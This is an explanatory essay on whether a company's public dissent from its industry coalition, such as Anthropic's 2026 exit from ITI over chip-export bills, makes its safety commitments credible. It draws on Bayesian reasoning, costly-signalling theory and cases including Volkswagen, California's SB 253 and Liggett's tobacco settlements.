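# When a company's public break with its industry makes its safety commitments more believable

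## Industry coalitions, public dissent and what makes a claim credible

In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, left the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a Washington trade association whose members include Google, OpenAI and Nvidia. Curi (2026), in *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips*, traced the decision to three chip-export bills that Anthropic supported and ITI had asked Congress to drop. Anthropic also makes public promises about how it will test its models for dangerous abilities and when it will restrict them. Should its departure from ITI change how much an observer believes those promises?

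Cigarette makers, power companies and software firms have all turned publicly against their own industries, which raises the question of whether doing so makes a company's safety commitments more believable. Firms in an industry usually take political positions together as an industry coalition, a group of firms that coordinate their positions over time, mostly through trade associations. Public dissent, or breaking ranks, is a firm's open statement or act against its coalition's position on a policy. Many dissenters also make safety commitments, which are stated promises about how they will test, limit or disclose the dangers of their products, and they want their dissent to make these promises more believable. But a company can break ranks out of conviction, because the proposed law would hurt its competitors, or because it wants a friendlier hearing from the government, and these motives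 look much alike from outside.

### What trade associations do and why firms join

A trade association is an organisation that its member firms fund and govern, mainly to represent their industry to governments, the press and the public. Scholars call it a peak association if it spans several industries, as the US Chamber of Commerce does. Associations write to legislators, testify at hearings and comment on draft rules. Many also set technical standards or sell their members training and insurance.

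Large trade associations accounted for more than 66% of the money spent by the 20 biggest lobbying spenders in the United States in 2023, according to Buchanan, Christiansen and colleagues (2025), in *Business Collective Action*, a review of 99 empirical studies. Most associations lobby much less. Egerod, Libgober and Thieme (2026), in *Who Governs the Business Association?*, followed 1,695 American associations and could match only 733 to any federal lobbying registration between 1998 and 2019.

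Pooled dues pay for lobbyists and research that a small firm could not afford alone. A large firm could afford them, but it gains the chance to speak for more than itself. A legislator who hears the same request from a whole industry has less reason to dismiss it as serving only one company. Buchanan and colleagues conclude from the literature that collective lobbying is almost always more effective than individual lobbying at securing particular laws. Associations also have regular access to officials, which can help a member in trouble. In March 2026, six months before Anthropic left, ITI wrote to the US defence secretary expressing concern about his plan to declare a company a supply-chain risk. The letter did not name the company, but Reuters identified it as Anthropic in *Big Tech group tells Pentagon's Hegseth they are 'concerned'* (2026).

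A firm may also join an industry association to protect its own reputation, because the association can ask for something unpopular on the firm's behalf, as Toenshoff (2026) argues in *Collective irresponsibility*.

### How many views become one position

ITI described its opposition to the chip bills as the "broad consensus position" of its members. The amount of agreement behind such a phrase depends on how the association makes decisions, which varies a good deal from one association to another.

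On paper, most are fairly democratic. Egerod and colleagues obtained the governing documents of 112 American associations. In 46% of them every member has one vote. Another 22% have some non-voting class of member but treat full members equally, and 9% put every member on the board. Only about 10% hand out votes in proportion to size or money, and 6% give no vote to members outside the board. (These shares are rough. The tax authority supplied usable documents for only about a third of the associations the researchers asked about, and the gaps were not random.)

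Larger companies, however, may have more influence within an association. Of the associations with data on dues, 87% charge some members more than others, and at the median the top rate is nearly four times the bottom one. Among publicly traded companies, those with a seat on an association's board have more than eight times the assets of others in their industry and are 25 percentage points more likely to lobby on their own. Board seats also seem to bring influence, since Egerod and colleagues found that an association becomes more likely to lobby after a firm that lobbies joins its board, mainly when the firm is large and the board changes slowly. Their main analysis did not show that unequal dues strengthen this effect.

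The same researchers describe a floor fight at the US Chamber of Commerce in 1962. The Chamber's board had endorsed President Kennedy's bill to cut tariffs, except for its aid to firms and workers hurt by imports, but the members still had to ratify that position at their annual meeting. About 1,000 delegates argued for two hours and voted it down. The Chamber's outgoing president called a second vote, which also failed. A third vote passed, in a hall that one angry delegate described as half empty, and the Chamber kept lobbying for the bill. Leaders can also change the membership instead of persuading it. In December 2017 the Financial Services Roundtable, an association of large American financial companies, rewrote its bylaws and removed 37 firms with about two months' notice. One was the insurer State Farm, whose chief executive was due to become the Roundtable's next chairman.

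Buchanan and colleagues sort this variety into two types of collective action. Representative action has to suit every member, so it tends to be cautious and to defend existing arrangements. Voluntary industry standards made this way often end up requiring only what the least willing member will accept. In controlled action, a few large firms or the association's own staff decide, and the result can go well beyond what most members want, or against it.

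A united position can also conceal evidence. Dodyk (2024), in *Information collusion in lobbying coalitions*, models two lobby groups and a policymaker who cares only about the quality of what they propose. Each group can pay for a study, whose result it can hide but not fake. Groups that lobby separately each have their own proposal and at most one study to support it. If they form a coalition, they have one proposal and up to two studies, so they can present a favorable study and leave out an unfavorable one. The policymaker cannot tell whether a missing study was suppressed or never run.

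With the values Dodyk uses to draw the model's figures, a policymaker who starts out 25% sure that a proposal is good should be 60% sure after seeing one favourable study from a group working alone. If the study comes from a coalition that would have run a second one after an unfavourable first result, the policymaker should be only about 51% sure. Coalitions behave this way in the model when the groups' aims differ moderately and the policymaker has no good alternative. When the alternative is strong, the groups need two favourable results to win, and the coalition then gives the policymaker better information. Dodyk has in mind short-lived alliances on a single issue and does not test the model on data, so applying it to a standing body like ITI is a reasonable guess.

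The joint position is therefore weak evidence about any single member. ITI's letter to Congress shows what the association decided to say, but not how many members would have opposed the bills on their own or how many disagreed and kept quiet. A company that dissents publicly may be the only member that disagrees, or just the first to say so.

### Forms of dissent, from weakest to strongest

The weakest form of dissent is private disagreement, where a member argues its case in committee, loses, and lets the association speak for it. Outsiders cannot check whether this happened, so if the company later says it objected internally, they have to take its word.

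The next option is silence, where the firm declines to sign a joint letter or to lobby alongside the others. Curi notes that Anthropic was the only major company not to directly sign a 2026 letter in support of open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run. Silence is hard to interpret because a firm that says nothing may disagree with its association, or it may agree entirely and prefer that the association take the blame.

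A public statement puts the company on record against its peers, but it can be vague. Endorsing a particular bill that the coalition opposes is stronger, because it ties the company to a specific text and lets the bill's sponsors rebut the claim that the industry is united. Giving money to campaign groups or candidates who are working to pass the bill is stronger still.

Resignation ranks highest because the firm gives up its vote, services and access, along with the association's help in the next dispute. It also weakens the firm's influence among its industry peers.

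This ordering is approximate. A company that was about to cancel its membership to save money gives up little by resigning in protest, while a firm that depends on its peers for business may risk a lot by making a blunt statement. Resignation also deprives the association of the member most likely to argue for a different position. And a membership can end without a protest, as it did for the firms that the Financial Services Roundtable removed.

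### Three claims that need separate evidence

When a company publicly breaks with its industry over a rule, its admirers and critics tend to conflate three questions: whether the company sincerely favours the rule, whether the rule is good, and whether the company will keep its own safety commitments.

A company's support for a rule is sincere, or genuine, if it prefers to have the rule, whether for profit, reputation or principle. Its support is strategic if it would rather not have the rule but backs it to gain access, soften the text or avoid blame. Whether the rule is a good one is a separate question. One of the chip bills would make companies track their chips to counter smuggling, and another would give Congress time to review certain export licences. Supporters say the bills would keep advanced chips away from China's military and AI laboratories, while ITI says they would weaken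 American companies in world markets. Working out Anthropic's motives would not settle this dispute, which is about trade and enforcement. A reader who decides that the bills are wise has still learned nothing about whether Anthropic would hold back a profitable model that failed its own safety tests.

Each claim can be true or false regardless of the others. For example, a carmaker with excellent brakes might campaign for a strict braking standard. It may sincerely want the standard because its rivals would fail it, and the standard may save lives, but the same carmaker may be hiding a fault in its steering.

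A company's willingness to accept a loss for the sake of a safety rule is some evidence of whether it will keep a safety promise when doing so becomes expensive, because the same executives often make both decisions. How strong that evidence is remains an empirical question. Credibility concerns only the promise, and means how much a statement or act should raise an informed observer's belief that the company will keep it.

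### Credibility as a change in the odds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, turns that definition into arithmetic. Call a company committed if it will keep its safety promises even when they become costly, and uncommitted if it will not. Then:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(dissent | committed) ÷ P(dissent | uncommitted)

The odds are the probability that the company is committed divided by the probability that it is not. Prior odds describe the observer's belief before the break, and posterior odds describe it afterward. P(dissent | committed) is the probability that a committed company in this position would break ranks in this way, and P(dissent | uncommitted) is the same probability for an uncommitted company. The likelihood ratio is the first of these two probabilities divided by the second.

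Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a company is committed to safety. The prior odds are 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.43. Suppose also that a committed company would publicly break with its industry with probability 0.6, and an uncommitted one with probability 0.3. A break is then twice as likely from a committed company, so seeing one doubles the odds to about 0.86 and raises the observer's estimate to 0.86 ÷ 1.86, or about 46%.

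Of 100 such companies, 30 would be committed and 70 would not. Eighteen of the committed companies and 21 of the uncommitted ones would break ranks, so 18 of the 39 dissenters would be committed, which is again 46%. Breaking ranks is fairly informative in this example, but an observer would still think the company will probably not keep its promises, because most companies of its kind would not.

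The same headlines might appear if uncommitted companies had almost as much reason to break ranks. With a ratio of only 1.1, the odds would rise from 0.43 to 0.47, and the belief from 30% to about 32%.

Only the ratio matters, so rarity alone does not make an act informative. Probabilities of 0.06 and 0.03 give the same 46%. Cheap talk, a statement that is equally easy to make whether or not it is true, has a ratio close to 1 and should change nobody's mind. A costly signal, an act that is easier for a sincere company than for an insincere one, has a ratio above 1. The ratio can also fall below 1 if breaking ranks benefits insincere companies most, in which case dissent should lower an observer's trust.

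The rule also applies to companies that stay in line, so an observer who gives a dissenter more credit should give its silent peers less. If a committed company dissents with probability 0.6 and an uncommitted one with probability 0.3, they stay in line with probabilities 0.4 and 0.7. An observer who initially sees a 30% chance that a company is committed should therefore lower that estimate to about 20% if the company doesn't dissent.

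The figures above are illustrations, because nobody has measured these probabilities for any real company. An observer can still estimate the ratio roughly by checking several things in order. The first is what the company did, since private grumbling and resignation call for different estimates. Next are what the company lost by breaking with its industry and what it stands to gain from the rule, since both affect how readily an uncommitted firm would have done the same. Whether regulation was coming anyway matters for the same reason, because a company gives up very little by supporting a law that will pass regardless. The observer can then check the company's other lobbying, which can show whether it privately opposed what it publicly praised. The company's later conduct is the most direct evidence of whether it keeps its promises, but it comes after the observer has had to make a first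 judgement.

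## Establishing what the company did: speaking alone, through an association, or not at all

To establish what a company did about a proposed rule, an observer has to find out what its association said, what the company said under its own name, and whether it kept paying the association's dues. News reports of a break often cover only the company's own statement, which can mislead because companies choose which views to state themselves and which to leave to an association.

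### Volkswagen on two European rules

In 2020 the European Union began debating Euro 7, a stricter set of limits on car exhaust. Volkswagen, Europe's largest carmaker, did not want to spend money on making its combustion engines cleaner. It lobbied against the limits through two trade associations, one European and one German, and made no public statement of its own. Bosch, Germany's largest maker of car parts, also complained about the cost of stricter limits, but it sent its own responses to public consultations and arranged its own meetings with policymakers. Volkswagen could have done the same, since it had more than twice as many lobbyists in Brussels as Bosch.

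A year later the EU consulted on phasing out combustion engines. Volkswagen had by then set ambitious targets for electric cars, and this time it lobbied in its own name for strict carbon dioxide targets. Powerful car associations lobbied against the phase-out. Anyone who had read only Volkswagen's own statements on the two rules would have thought it welcomed environmental regulation.

Toenshoff, who describes both episodes, attributes the difference to reputation. Volkswagen sells cars to consumers and is publicly traded, so it could lose customers and investors by taking an unpopular position. Bosch belongs to a foundation and the Bosch family, and its parts business sells mainly to other companies.

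An association protects a member's reputation in two ways. Outsiders can't tell which members wanted the position, and even if they blame every member equally, no member loses ground to a competitor. A customer who wanted to punish the whole industry would have to stop buying the product. The association is also less vulnerable to public disapproval because it is funded by its members' dues. But an association spreads credit among its members too, so a firm with a popular view does better to voice it alone. Toenshoff uses the term "collective irresponsibility" for the resulting pattern, in which companies voice unpopular positions through associations and popular ones under their own names.

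### Climate lobbying by about 450 companies

Toenshoff first looked for this pattern in data from InfluenceMap, a non-profit that rates the climate lobbying of more than 450 large companies. The ratings run from 0, for lobbying wholly at odds with the Paris climate agreement, to 100. In February 2025 the lowest company score was 15, for an Australian energy supplier, and the highest was 89, for the software company Adobe. InfluenceMap also scores each company on the associations it belongs to, giving more weight to those where it has a leading role. Toenshoff classed about 38% of the companies as consumer-facing, meaning they sell recognisable products to the public and face competition.

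The gap between a company's own score and its associations' score was about 7 points wider, in the climate-friendly direction, for consumer-facing companies than for other companies. It was about 5 points wider when comparing companies in the same sector.

Part of the gap comes from what companies say. When a company and its associations both took a position on the same topic, such as carbon taxes, the company's position was the more climate-friendly one in 72% of cases for consumer-facing companies and 63% for other companies. Companies that sell only to other businesses were also usually friendlier than their associations, perhaps because they too have employees and investors to please.

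The rest comes from consumer-facing companies' silence. When associations lobbied clearly against climate policy, these companies stayed silent on the topic in about 33.5% of cases, compared with 26% for other companies. When associations lobbied clearly in favour, consumer-facing companies stayed silent in about 4% of cases and other companies in 10.5%. Consumer-facing companies were therefore about eight times as likely to stay silent when their association opposed climate policy as when it supported it.

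These are correlations, and companies that sell to the public may differ from others in ways that Toenshoff could not measure. The data also match positions by topic rather than by bill. A company and its association may both have a position on carbon taxes, but on different taxes in different countries. Toenshoff thinks this makes the figures understate how often companies choose silence.

### An experiment with airline customers

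Hiding behind an association helps a company only if customers react less to the association's lobbying than to its own. Toenshoff tested this on 3,638 people in Germany, the Netherlands, France and Italy. All read a short text about aviation emissions and the climate rules governments were considering. Some also read about lobbying by one or more of three organisations: an airline that supported climate rules, an airline that opposed them, and an airline association that opposed them. They then imagined booking a holiday and chose between the two airlines' flights. The fares were equal in one comparison, and in three others the airline that opposed climate rules was cheaper by €4, €8 or €30.

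| Lobbying that respondents read about | Increase in choosing the supportive airline, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Opposed airline | 28 |
| Supportive airline | 28 |
| Both airlines | 38 |
| Association only | No effect |
| Association and opposed airline | About 21 |
| Association and supportive airline | 30 |
| All three | 36 |

People who read only about the association thought less of both airlines, but they were no more likely to take the train instead or to say they would fly less in future. The opposed airline did worst when respondents knew its own position, and it lost less if the association had lobbied alongside it.

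The choices were hypothetical, and people made them just after reading about the lobbying, so real customers would probably react much less. Companies still seem to worry. One association representative told Toenshoff that member companies were "terrified" of how consumers and investors would react to their lobbying.

The airline that supported the policy gained about as much when the association was lobbying against the policy (30 points) as when respondents read only about the airline's own lobbying (28). If real customers behave the same way, a company can get full credit for a popular statement while its association lobbies against the policy.

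### How much a popular statement should change an observer's mind

Companies can be sincere when they take popular positions. Volkswagen had bet on electric cars and probably did want the phase-out. But an observer who sees only a company's own statements sees a flattering selection of its views.

An image-conscious company that agrees with the public will tend to say so whether or not it would keep a costly safety promise, which brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1. Suppose that, in the earlier example, the dissent is popular and this raises an uncommitted company's probability of breaking ranks from 0.3 to 0.5. The ratio then falls from 2 to 1.2, and a break raises the observer's belief from 30% to only about 34%, instead of 46%. (The committed company might also speak up more often, which would offset some of the fall.)

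In Toenshoff's experiment, the effects were much larger among people who worried about climate change, so a company whose customers don't care about a rule gains less by endorsing it. The opinions of its own customers, staff and investors are therefore a better guide than a national poll to what it stands to gain. Dissent that these people dislike, or will never hear about, is harder to explain as concern for image.

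An observer should also list the topics on which the association lobbied while the company kept quiet. A company that speaks up only when its view is popular behaves as Toenshoff's theory predicts.

### Members who dissent and stay: California's climate disclosure law

Many companies criticise an association's position but keep paying its dues. In 2023 California's legislature considered SB 253, a bill to make companies that did business in the state and had more than $1 billion in annual revenue publish their greenhouse gas emissions. They would have to report emissions from their own operations (Scope 1), from the energy they bought (Scope 2), and from their suppliers, customers and other indirect sources (Scope 3).

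Two letters dated 14 August 2023 went to the same committee of the California State Assembly. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill in *SB 253 (Wiener) Climate Corporate Accountability Act* (2023), on behalf of about 90 organisations, including TechNet, an association of technology companies. The chamber argued that large companies would drop small suppliers that could not measure their emissions, and that Scope 3 figures were too unreliable to compare. Microsoft, Adobe, IKEA's American arm and 12 other organisations signed the second letter, *Leading Companies and Institutions Support the Climate Corporate Data Accountability Act* (2023). They wrote that they were already disclosing their emissions and that the bill would "level the playing field". Google, Salesforce and Apple issued their own statements of support, according to Ceres (2023), a non-profit that co-sponsored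 the bill.

This support may have decided the outcome. A nearly identical bill had fallen a few votes short in the previous session, but the governor signed SB 253 in 2023. In *US companies remain with associations despite divergence on climate*, Meager (2024) reports a climate campaigner's view that SB 253 could also have failed if large companies had not spoken up.

Business associations sued to block the law in 2024. In November 2026 a federal appeals court held that the Scope 3 requirement probably violated the constitutional protection of free speech but let the Scope 1 and 2 requirements stand, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). Microsoft and its co-signers had told legislators that supply-chain emissions were more than 11 times as large as those from companies' own operations. The associations'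 lawsuit therefore stopped, at least for now, the reporting of most of the emissions the letter was about.

Some companies that had backed the bill were paying members of the associations that sued. The plaintiffs named in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Randolph* include the US Chamber, the California Chamber and the Los Angeles County Business Federation. Google's 2025 list, *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations*, includes all three, as well as TechNet. The *Salesforce* entry in InfluenceMap's LobbyMap database lists the company as a member of both the US and California chambers.

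Microsoft's position is less clear. Meager counts it among the members that broke with the California Chamber. Microsoft listed the chamber among its memberships for the 2021 financial year, but not for the 2024 financial year, which began in July 2023. It may have left before the committee received the two letters, or it may have paid less than $25,000, the smallest amount on the list. It kept paying the US Chamber, giving it between $500,000 and $999,999 in the financial year in which the US Chamber sued. The US Chamber used $283,500 of that for expenses that companies cannot deduct from their taxes, a category that includes lobbying.

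Dues go into a common fund, so these records don't show that any of the three companies paid for the lawsuit. They do show that a company can publicly back a law while funding an organisation that is trying to overturn it, and that a report of the public support alone would omit the funding.

### Reasons for staying, and why outsiders cannot check them

Google says on its *Transparency* page that working with an outside group does not mean endorsing its whole agenda, and Salesforce includes a similar disclaimer in its *U.S. Political Engagement Report* (2026). Meager found that at least 37 companies had stated in public filings that their policy position differed from that of their trade associations, yet all remained members. A former head of sustainability at a large technology company told her that the chamber represented the company well on cybersecurity, data privacy and tax, which outweighed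 their disagreement over climate. Another argued that leaving brings attention for one news cycle and that lasting change has to come from inside.

There is some evidence that companies can change an association's position from within. In *Attention Businesses*, the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation, credits a group of member companies with shifting the US Chamber's stance on climate change. The Chamber set up a climate task force and publicly accepted that humans contribute to climate change. However, Apple and several other companies had left the Chamber over climate in 2009, and their departures may also have contributed to the shift. The shift was also limited, since the Chamber later sued California.

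A company earns no public credit for arguing hard in private, as Toenshoff points out, so a company that does it anyway may well be sincere. But outsiders can't check which members argued in private, so any member can claim to be working from within, whether or not it is. Bruce Freed, who heads the Center for Political Accountability, a group that tracks corporate political spending, told Meager that the case for staying in an association is a "cop-out". Associations depend on their members' fees, he argued, so companies can tell them to stop obstructing climate policy. Google already forbids associations to use its payments for "political expenditures" and reserves the right to stop paying if they do.

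WRI suggests three reasons why a company's position might differ from its association's. The company may not know what the association is doing, or it may know and value the membership for other reasons. A few companies may even differ deliberately, to win praise for themselves while the association protects business as usual. Ignorance is plausible in large companies, where a sustainability team can adopt a climate target without the lobbyists hearing of it. But it is a poor explanation for Google and Salesforce. Salesforce reviews its memberships at least once a year, and Google wrote in its *2023 Environmental Report* that it assesses whether its associations' work fits the Paris agreement.

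It is much harder to tell whether a company is deliberately supporting both sides or reluctantly compromising, because it makes the same public statement and pays the same dues either way. A company that wants outsiders to believe it is trying to change an association from within can give them evidence they can check. WRI recommends that the company publish an audit of its associations' positions, set criteria and a timetable for leaving, and publicly contradict an association whenever it disagrees with it. Shell, for example, published a review of 19 associations and left one of them over climate policy.

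### Which documents to collect

The most useful documents are the letters that companies and associations send to legislators and regulators, because they are dated and usually refer to a particular version of a bill. The California Chamber's letter opposed SB 253 "as amended July 12, 2023". A company may support one version and oppose the next, so an observer should match each letter to the version it addressed. The EU publishes comments on its draft laws, and freedom-of-information requests sometimes turn up notes of private meetings.

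Legislative staff also write bill analyses that list supporters and opponents, but these can be incomplete. The Senate Rules Committee's *SB 253* (2023), the final Senate analysis of the bill, lists the California Chamber and TechNet as opponents and Patagonia and IKEA as supporters. Microsoft, Google, Salesforce and Apple appear on neither list, so a researcher who relied on that analysis alone would conclude that all four had stayed silent. The news organisation CalMatters compiles a database of positions on California bills from testimony and written submissions, with company pages such as *Microsoft Corporation*, but the database has no data for 2019 to 2022.

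Membership disclosures show which companies kept paying an association, but they vary in detail. Google names its associations without saying what it pays them, while Microsoft groups them by the size of the payment. LobbyMap describes Salesforce's list as partial. Comparing lists from several years helps, because a company can let a membership lapse without announcing it, and an older list can make a former member look like a current one.

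An observer should keep collecting evidence after a law passes, because opponents then turn to the regulator and the courts. In 2025 the California Chamber and its allies wrote to the agency in charge of the disclosure laws, called the laws unconstitutional, and asked the agency to limit the laws' costs if it implemented them anyway. Court filings name the associations that are suing, so an observer can check whether the companies that supported the law list those associations among their memberships.

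## Estimating what the dissent cost the company

A sacrifice is evidence that a company is sincere only if an insincere company would have found it harder to make. So people are only partly right when they trust a company more because its stand appears to involve a large sacrifice, as they tend to do.

### The condition for a costly signal

Spence worked out the condition for job applicants in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his example, some workers produce 1 unit of value and others produce 2, and an employer cannot tell them apart before hiring. Applicants can buy education, which does not make them more productive. Buying *y* units costs a less productive worker *y* and a more productive one *y*/2. The employer pays a wage of 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* units and 1 to everyone else.

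A less productive worker who buys *y*\* units of education ends up with 2 − *y*\*, which is more than the basic wage of 1 only if *y*\* is below 1. A more productive worker ends up with 2 − *y*\*/2, which is more than 1 as long as *y*\* is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups. Below 1 everyone buys the education and above 2 nobody does, so the employer can't tell the groups apart. If education cost both groups the same, no threshold would separate them.

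For companies, call one sincere if it will keep its safety promises and insincere if it will not (the committed and uncommitted companies of the earlier arithmetic). Dissent separates them if:

cost to a sincere company < benefit of being believed < cost to an insincere company

Suppose that being believed is worth $50 million to a company, sincere or not, in contracts, recruits and goodwill from regulators. Suppose also that dissenting costs a sincere company $30 million and an insincere one $80 million. The sincere company would gain $20 million by dissenting, while the insincere one would lose $30 million and so would not dissent. An observer who knew these figures could treat dissent as proof of sincerity.

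If the insincere company's cost is instead $40 million, it gains $10 million by dissenting, so both companies dissent. The likelihood ratio is 1, so an observer's belief in the company's sincerity should not change. Multiplying every figure in this case by ten would leave the ratio at 1. The sincere company would give up $300 million, which would look more impressive, but an insincere company would still gain by copying it.

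Observers know real costs only roughly, so most cases fall in between. As an example, the benefit could still be $50 million, with a sincere company's cost equally likely to be anywhere from $20 million to $70 million and an insincere company's anywhere from $35 million to $85 million. Then 60% of sincere companies and 30% of insincere ones would break with the industry. With these same probabilities, an observer's belief rose from 30% to 46% earlier.

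It is useful to ask of each loss whether an insincere company could also have borne it. A company that resigns from its association bears the losses of leaving whether or not it is sincere. Its peers may also retaliate, as oil companies that broke with their industry have found, and they have no particular reason to treat a sincere company less harshly. Other losses are greater for an insincere company. If it plans to cut corners, it will want its association's protection when regulators notice. It would also have to change its practices if the rule it endorsed became law.

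Spence counted time and mental effort as costs, as well as money, and pointed out that job applicants need not think of themselves as signalling. Likewise, a company that publicly breaks with its industry only because it disagrees still gives outsiders evidence.

### Four kinds of cost

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) sorted the costs of a signal by whether the sender incurs them now or later and whether their size depends on what the sender does afterward. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the resulting four types to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). Both works deal mainly with governments, but the same scheme fits corporate dissent.

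| Kind of cost | When the company pays | Does keeping its word change the cost? | Example in a break with the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes: it pays only if it goes back on its word | Publicly pledging to support a named bill until it passes |
| Sunk | Now | No | Giving money to the campaign for the bill |
| Installment | Later | No | Doing without the association's help for years after resigning |
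| Reducible | Now | Yes: it recovers some of the cost if it follows through | Building the testing systems that the bill would require |

One act can combine several of these costs. A company that resigns from its trade association in January forfeits the rest of the year's dues, which is a sunk cost, and begins to incur the installment cost of working alone. Installment costs are less binding than they look, because the company can rejoin once the publicity has passed.

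Tied-hands and reducible costs are the more promising evidence, since an insincere company expects them to be higher. It expects to break its pledge and be blamed for it (a tied-hands cost), and it has less use for a testing system, so it would recover less of what it spent on one (a reducible cost). Sunk and installment costs are the same for sincere and insincere companies, so they distinguish the two only if the insincere company has less to gain from being believed.

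Tying hands works only if somebody will notice a broken promise and punish it severely enough. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines this problem for a United States that wants to assure other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive government that expected enormous power from the AI could accept any ordinary cost until it had the AI, then break its word. An AI company that expects enormous profits could reason the same way about the cost of leaving a trade association. The benefit of being believed would then exceed the cost for both types.

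Patell and Guest add that most models of signalling assume the sender's character stays fixed. But governments and companies change their personnel and aims. An act that revealed a chief executive's real convictions may be weak evidence of how the company will behave under a successor, or of how the same person will behave once far more money is at stake.

Quek also tested reactions to the four kinds of cost in experiments with 1,707 American adults. Participants read about a country that threatened war over territory, and about a signal that cost it 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They rated how likely the country was to carry out the threat. A cost of 10 of any kind made the threat more believable, while a cost of 2 did so only when it was reducible. The participants did not know what the same signal would have cost a country that was bluffing, so they took large sunk costs as a sign that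 the threat was real without the information the theory requires. If people judge companies the same way, a rich company can gain some trust just by spending conspicuously.

### How the Georgetown researchers saw AI companies in 2023

CSET's brief includes a case study of OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI published a system card, a document describing the risks of its GPT-4 model. The researchers thought the card did little for OpenAI's reputation for safety, because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had pushed competitors to hurry their own products. Anthropic had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released something similar. The researchers classed the revenue it gave up as an installment cost and concluded the delay had made its safety commitments more credible.

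One of them, Helen Toner, sat on OpenAI's board at the time. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, the criticism led to a confrontation between her and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

An insincere company in Anthropic's position would have lost much the same revenue by waiting. Anthropic's delay is therefore evidence of sincerity only if an insincere company would have gained less from waiting, for example because it did not care whether its rivals cut corners. That is plausible, but the size of the lost revenue does not establish it.

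The judgement also dates from 2023. That year, Rosenstock (2023) warned in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* that AI companies can send signals that require little sacrifice without changing their behaviour, while signals that require a large sacrifice may be incompatible with competitive success. In 2026 Anthropic loosened its safety policy. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said in an interview quoted by Futurism that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The policy had always allowed for revision if other developers did not make similar commitments, so Anthropic could argue that it had broken no promise. But an observer who had taken the 2022 delay as a sign that the company would keep making such sacrifices alone would have been too confident.

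### Speaking to regulators and peers at once

Public dissent also reaches two audiences, which can make it informative even if it costs the company nothing. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) gives the example of a firm that talks about its profits to a credit-rating agency and to its workers' union. The firm always wants the agency to think profits are high and the union to think they are low, so neither should believe what it hears in private. In public, the firm has to tell both the same story. A lie that helps it with one audience hurts it with the other, which may be enough to keep it honest. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

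A company that breaks with its industry is in a similar position between regulators and its peers. Suppose regulators' trust is worth 3 to any company. Its peers' goodwill is worth 2 to a sincere company and 4 to an insincere one, which needs their help to fight rules it would fail. In private, either company would tell regulators it favours a rule and tell its peers it opposes it, but in public it has to choose. The sincere company endorses the rule because it gains 3 and loses only 2, while the insincere one stays loyal to its peers because it would lose 4 to gain 3.

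This is Spence's condition again, applied to the loss of peers' goodwill. Making enemies is not enough to make a company believable. If that goodwill were worth 2 to both companies, both would endorse the rule, and regulators would learn nothing from their endorsements.

The reasoning assumes that the company can't privately tell its peers to ignore its public statements. A company that praises a bill while paying a trade association to fight it may be doing that, which would give its peers little reason to punish it. Angry reactions from peers are some evidence that the company hasn't reassured them, although peers can also fake a quarrel.

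A second audience sometimes makes a speaker less honest. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion, and one of their examples is a reference letter, whose writer may be less frank if the candidate will read it. A company might likewise admit a fault to a regulator in confidence but deny it in front of customers and competitors. So public dissent isn't always more candid than a private conversation, even though it is easier to verify.

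The general idea has some experimental support. Battaglini and Makarov, in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, found that adding a second listener changed what senders told the first. Outside the laboratory, many public gestures carry little risk with any audience. Foster (2020), in *Strategic Symbolic Politics*, studies political acts that are both free and inconsequential, such as cosponsoring some bills, and notes that at first it seems doubtful that they can convey information. A company could do the equivalent by praising a bill that has no chance of passing, and its peers would hardly mind.

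### Liggett settles

For decades American cigarette makers contested every smoker's claim, whatever the expense. In 1994 their chief executives swore before Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. This defence depended on every company taking part, because all of them had access to damaging internal papers.

Liggett, the smallest of the five leading cigarette manufacturers, broke with the rest of the industry in March 1996. Bennett LeBow, who controlled its parent company, Brooke Group, settled a class action by smokers and, two days later, lawsuits by five states seeking to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. *Wealth Creation and Destruction from Brooke Group's Tobacco Litigation Strategy* (Dahiya and Yermack, 1999) reports that Liggett agreed to pay a small share of its profits for 25 years, submit to regulation by the Food and Drug Administration, stop marketing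 cigarettes to minors, and help the states against its competitors.

A second settlement, with 22 states, followed on 20 March 1997. According to The New York Times (1997), Liggett agreed to acknowledge that smoking is addictive and causes cancer, and that some tobacco marketing had targeted minors. It would print a warning about addiction on its packs, turn over documents and let its employees testify freely. It would also pay a quarter of its pre-tax profits for 25 years, plus up to $25 million.

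A quarter of Liggett's profits was not much money. They had come to about $8 million the year before, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Tobacco Firm Settles Suits, Clears the Air*, so the states could expect roughly $2 million a year. Dahiya and Yermack's figures for 1995 show how far Liggett's parent was from its larger competitors:

| 1995 | Brooke Group (Liggett) | RJR Nabisco | Philip Morris |
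|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the US cigarette market | 2% | 28% | 43% |
| Total sales | $338 million | $16.0 billion | $53.1 billion |
| Earnings before interest, tax and depreciation | $14 million | $3.6 billion | $12.1 billion |
| Long-term debt as a share of capital | 72% | 56% | 15% |

LeBow owned 56.5% of Brooke Group, so he would collect more than half of any gain from his gamble, while the company's creditors would bear most of any loss. He also had reason to fear not taking the gamble. PBS reports that Liggett was running out of money and that LeBow expected a loss to even one state in court to bankrupt it.

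### What LeBow wanted from RJR Nabisco

At the time of the first settlement, LeBow and the investor Carl Icahn held just under 5% of RJR Nabisco, which made cigarettes and food. They wanted it to spin off the food business to protect those assets from smokers' lawsuits. LeBow also hoped to merge RJR's tobacco business with Liggett.

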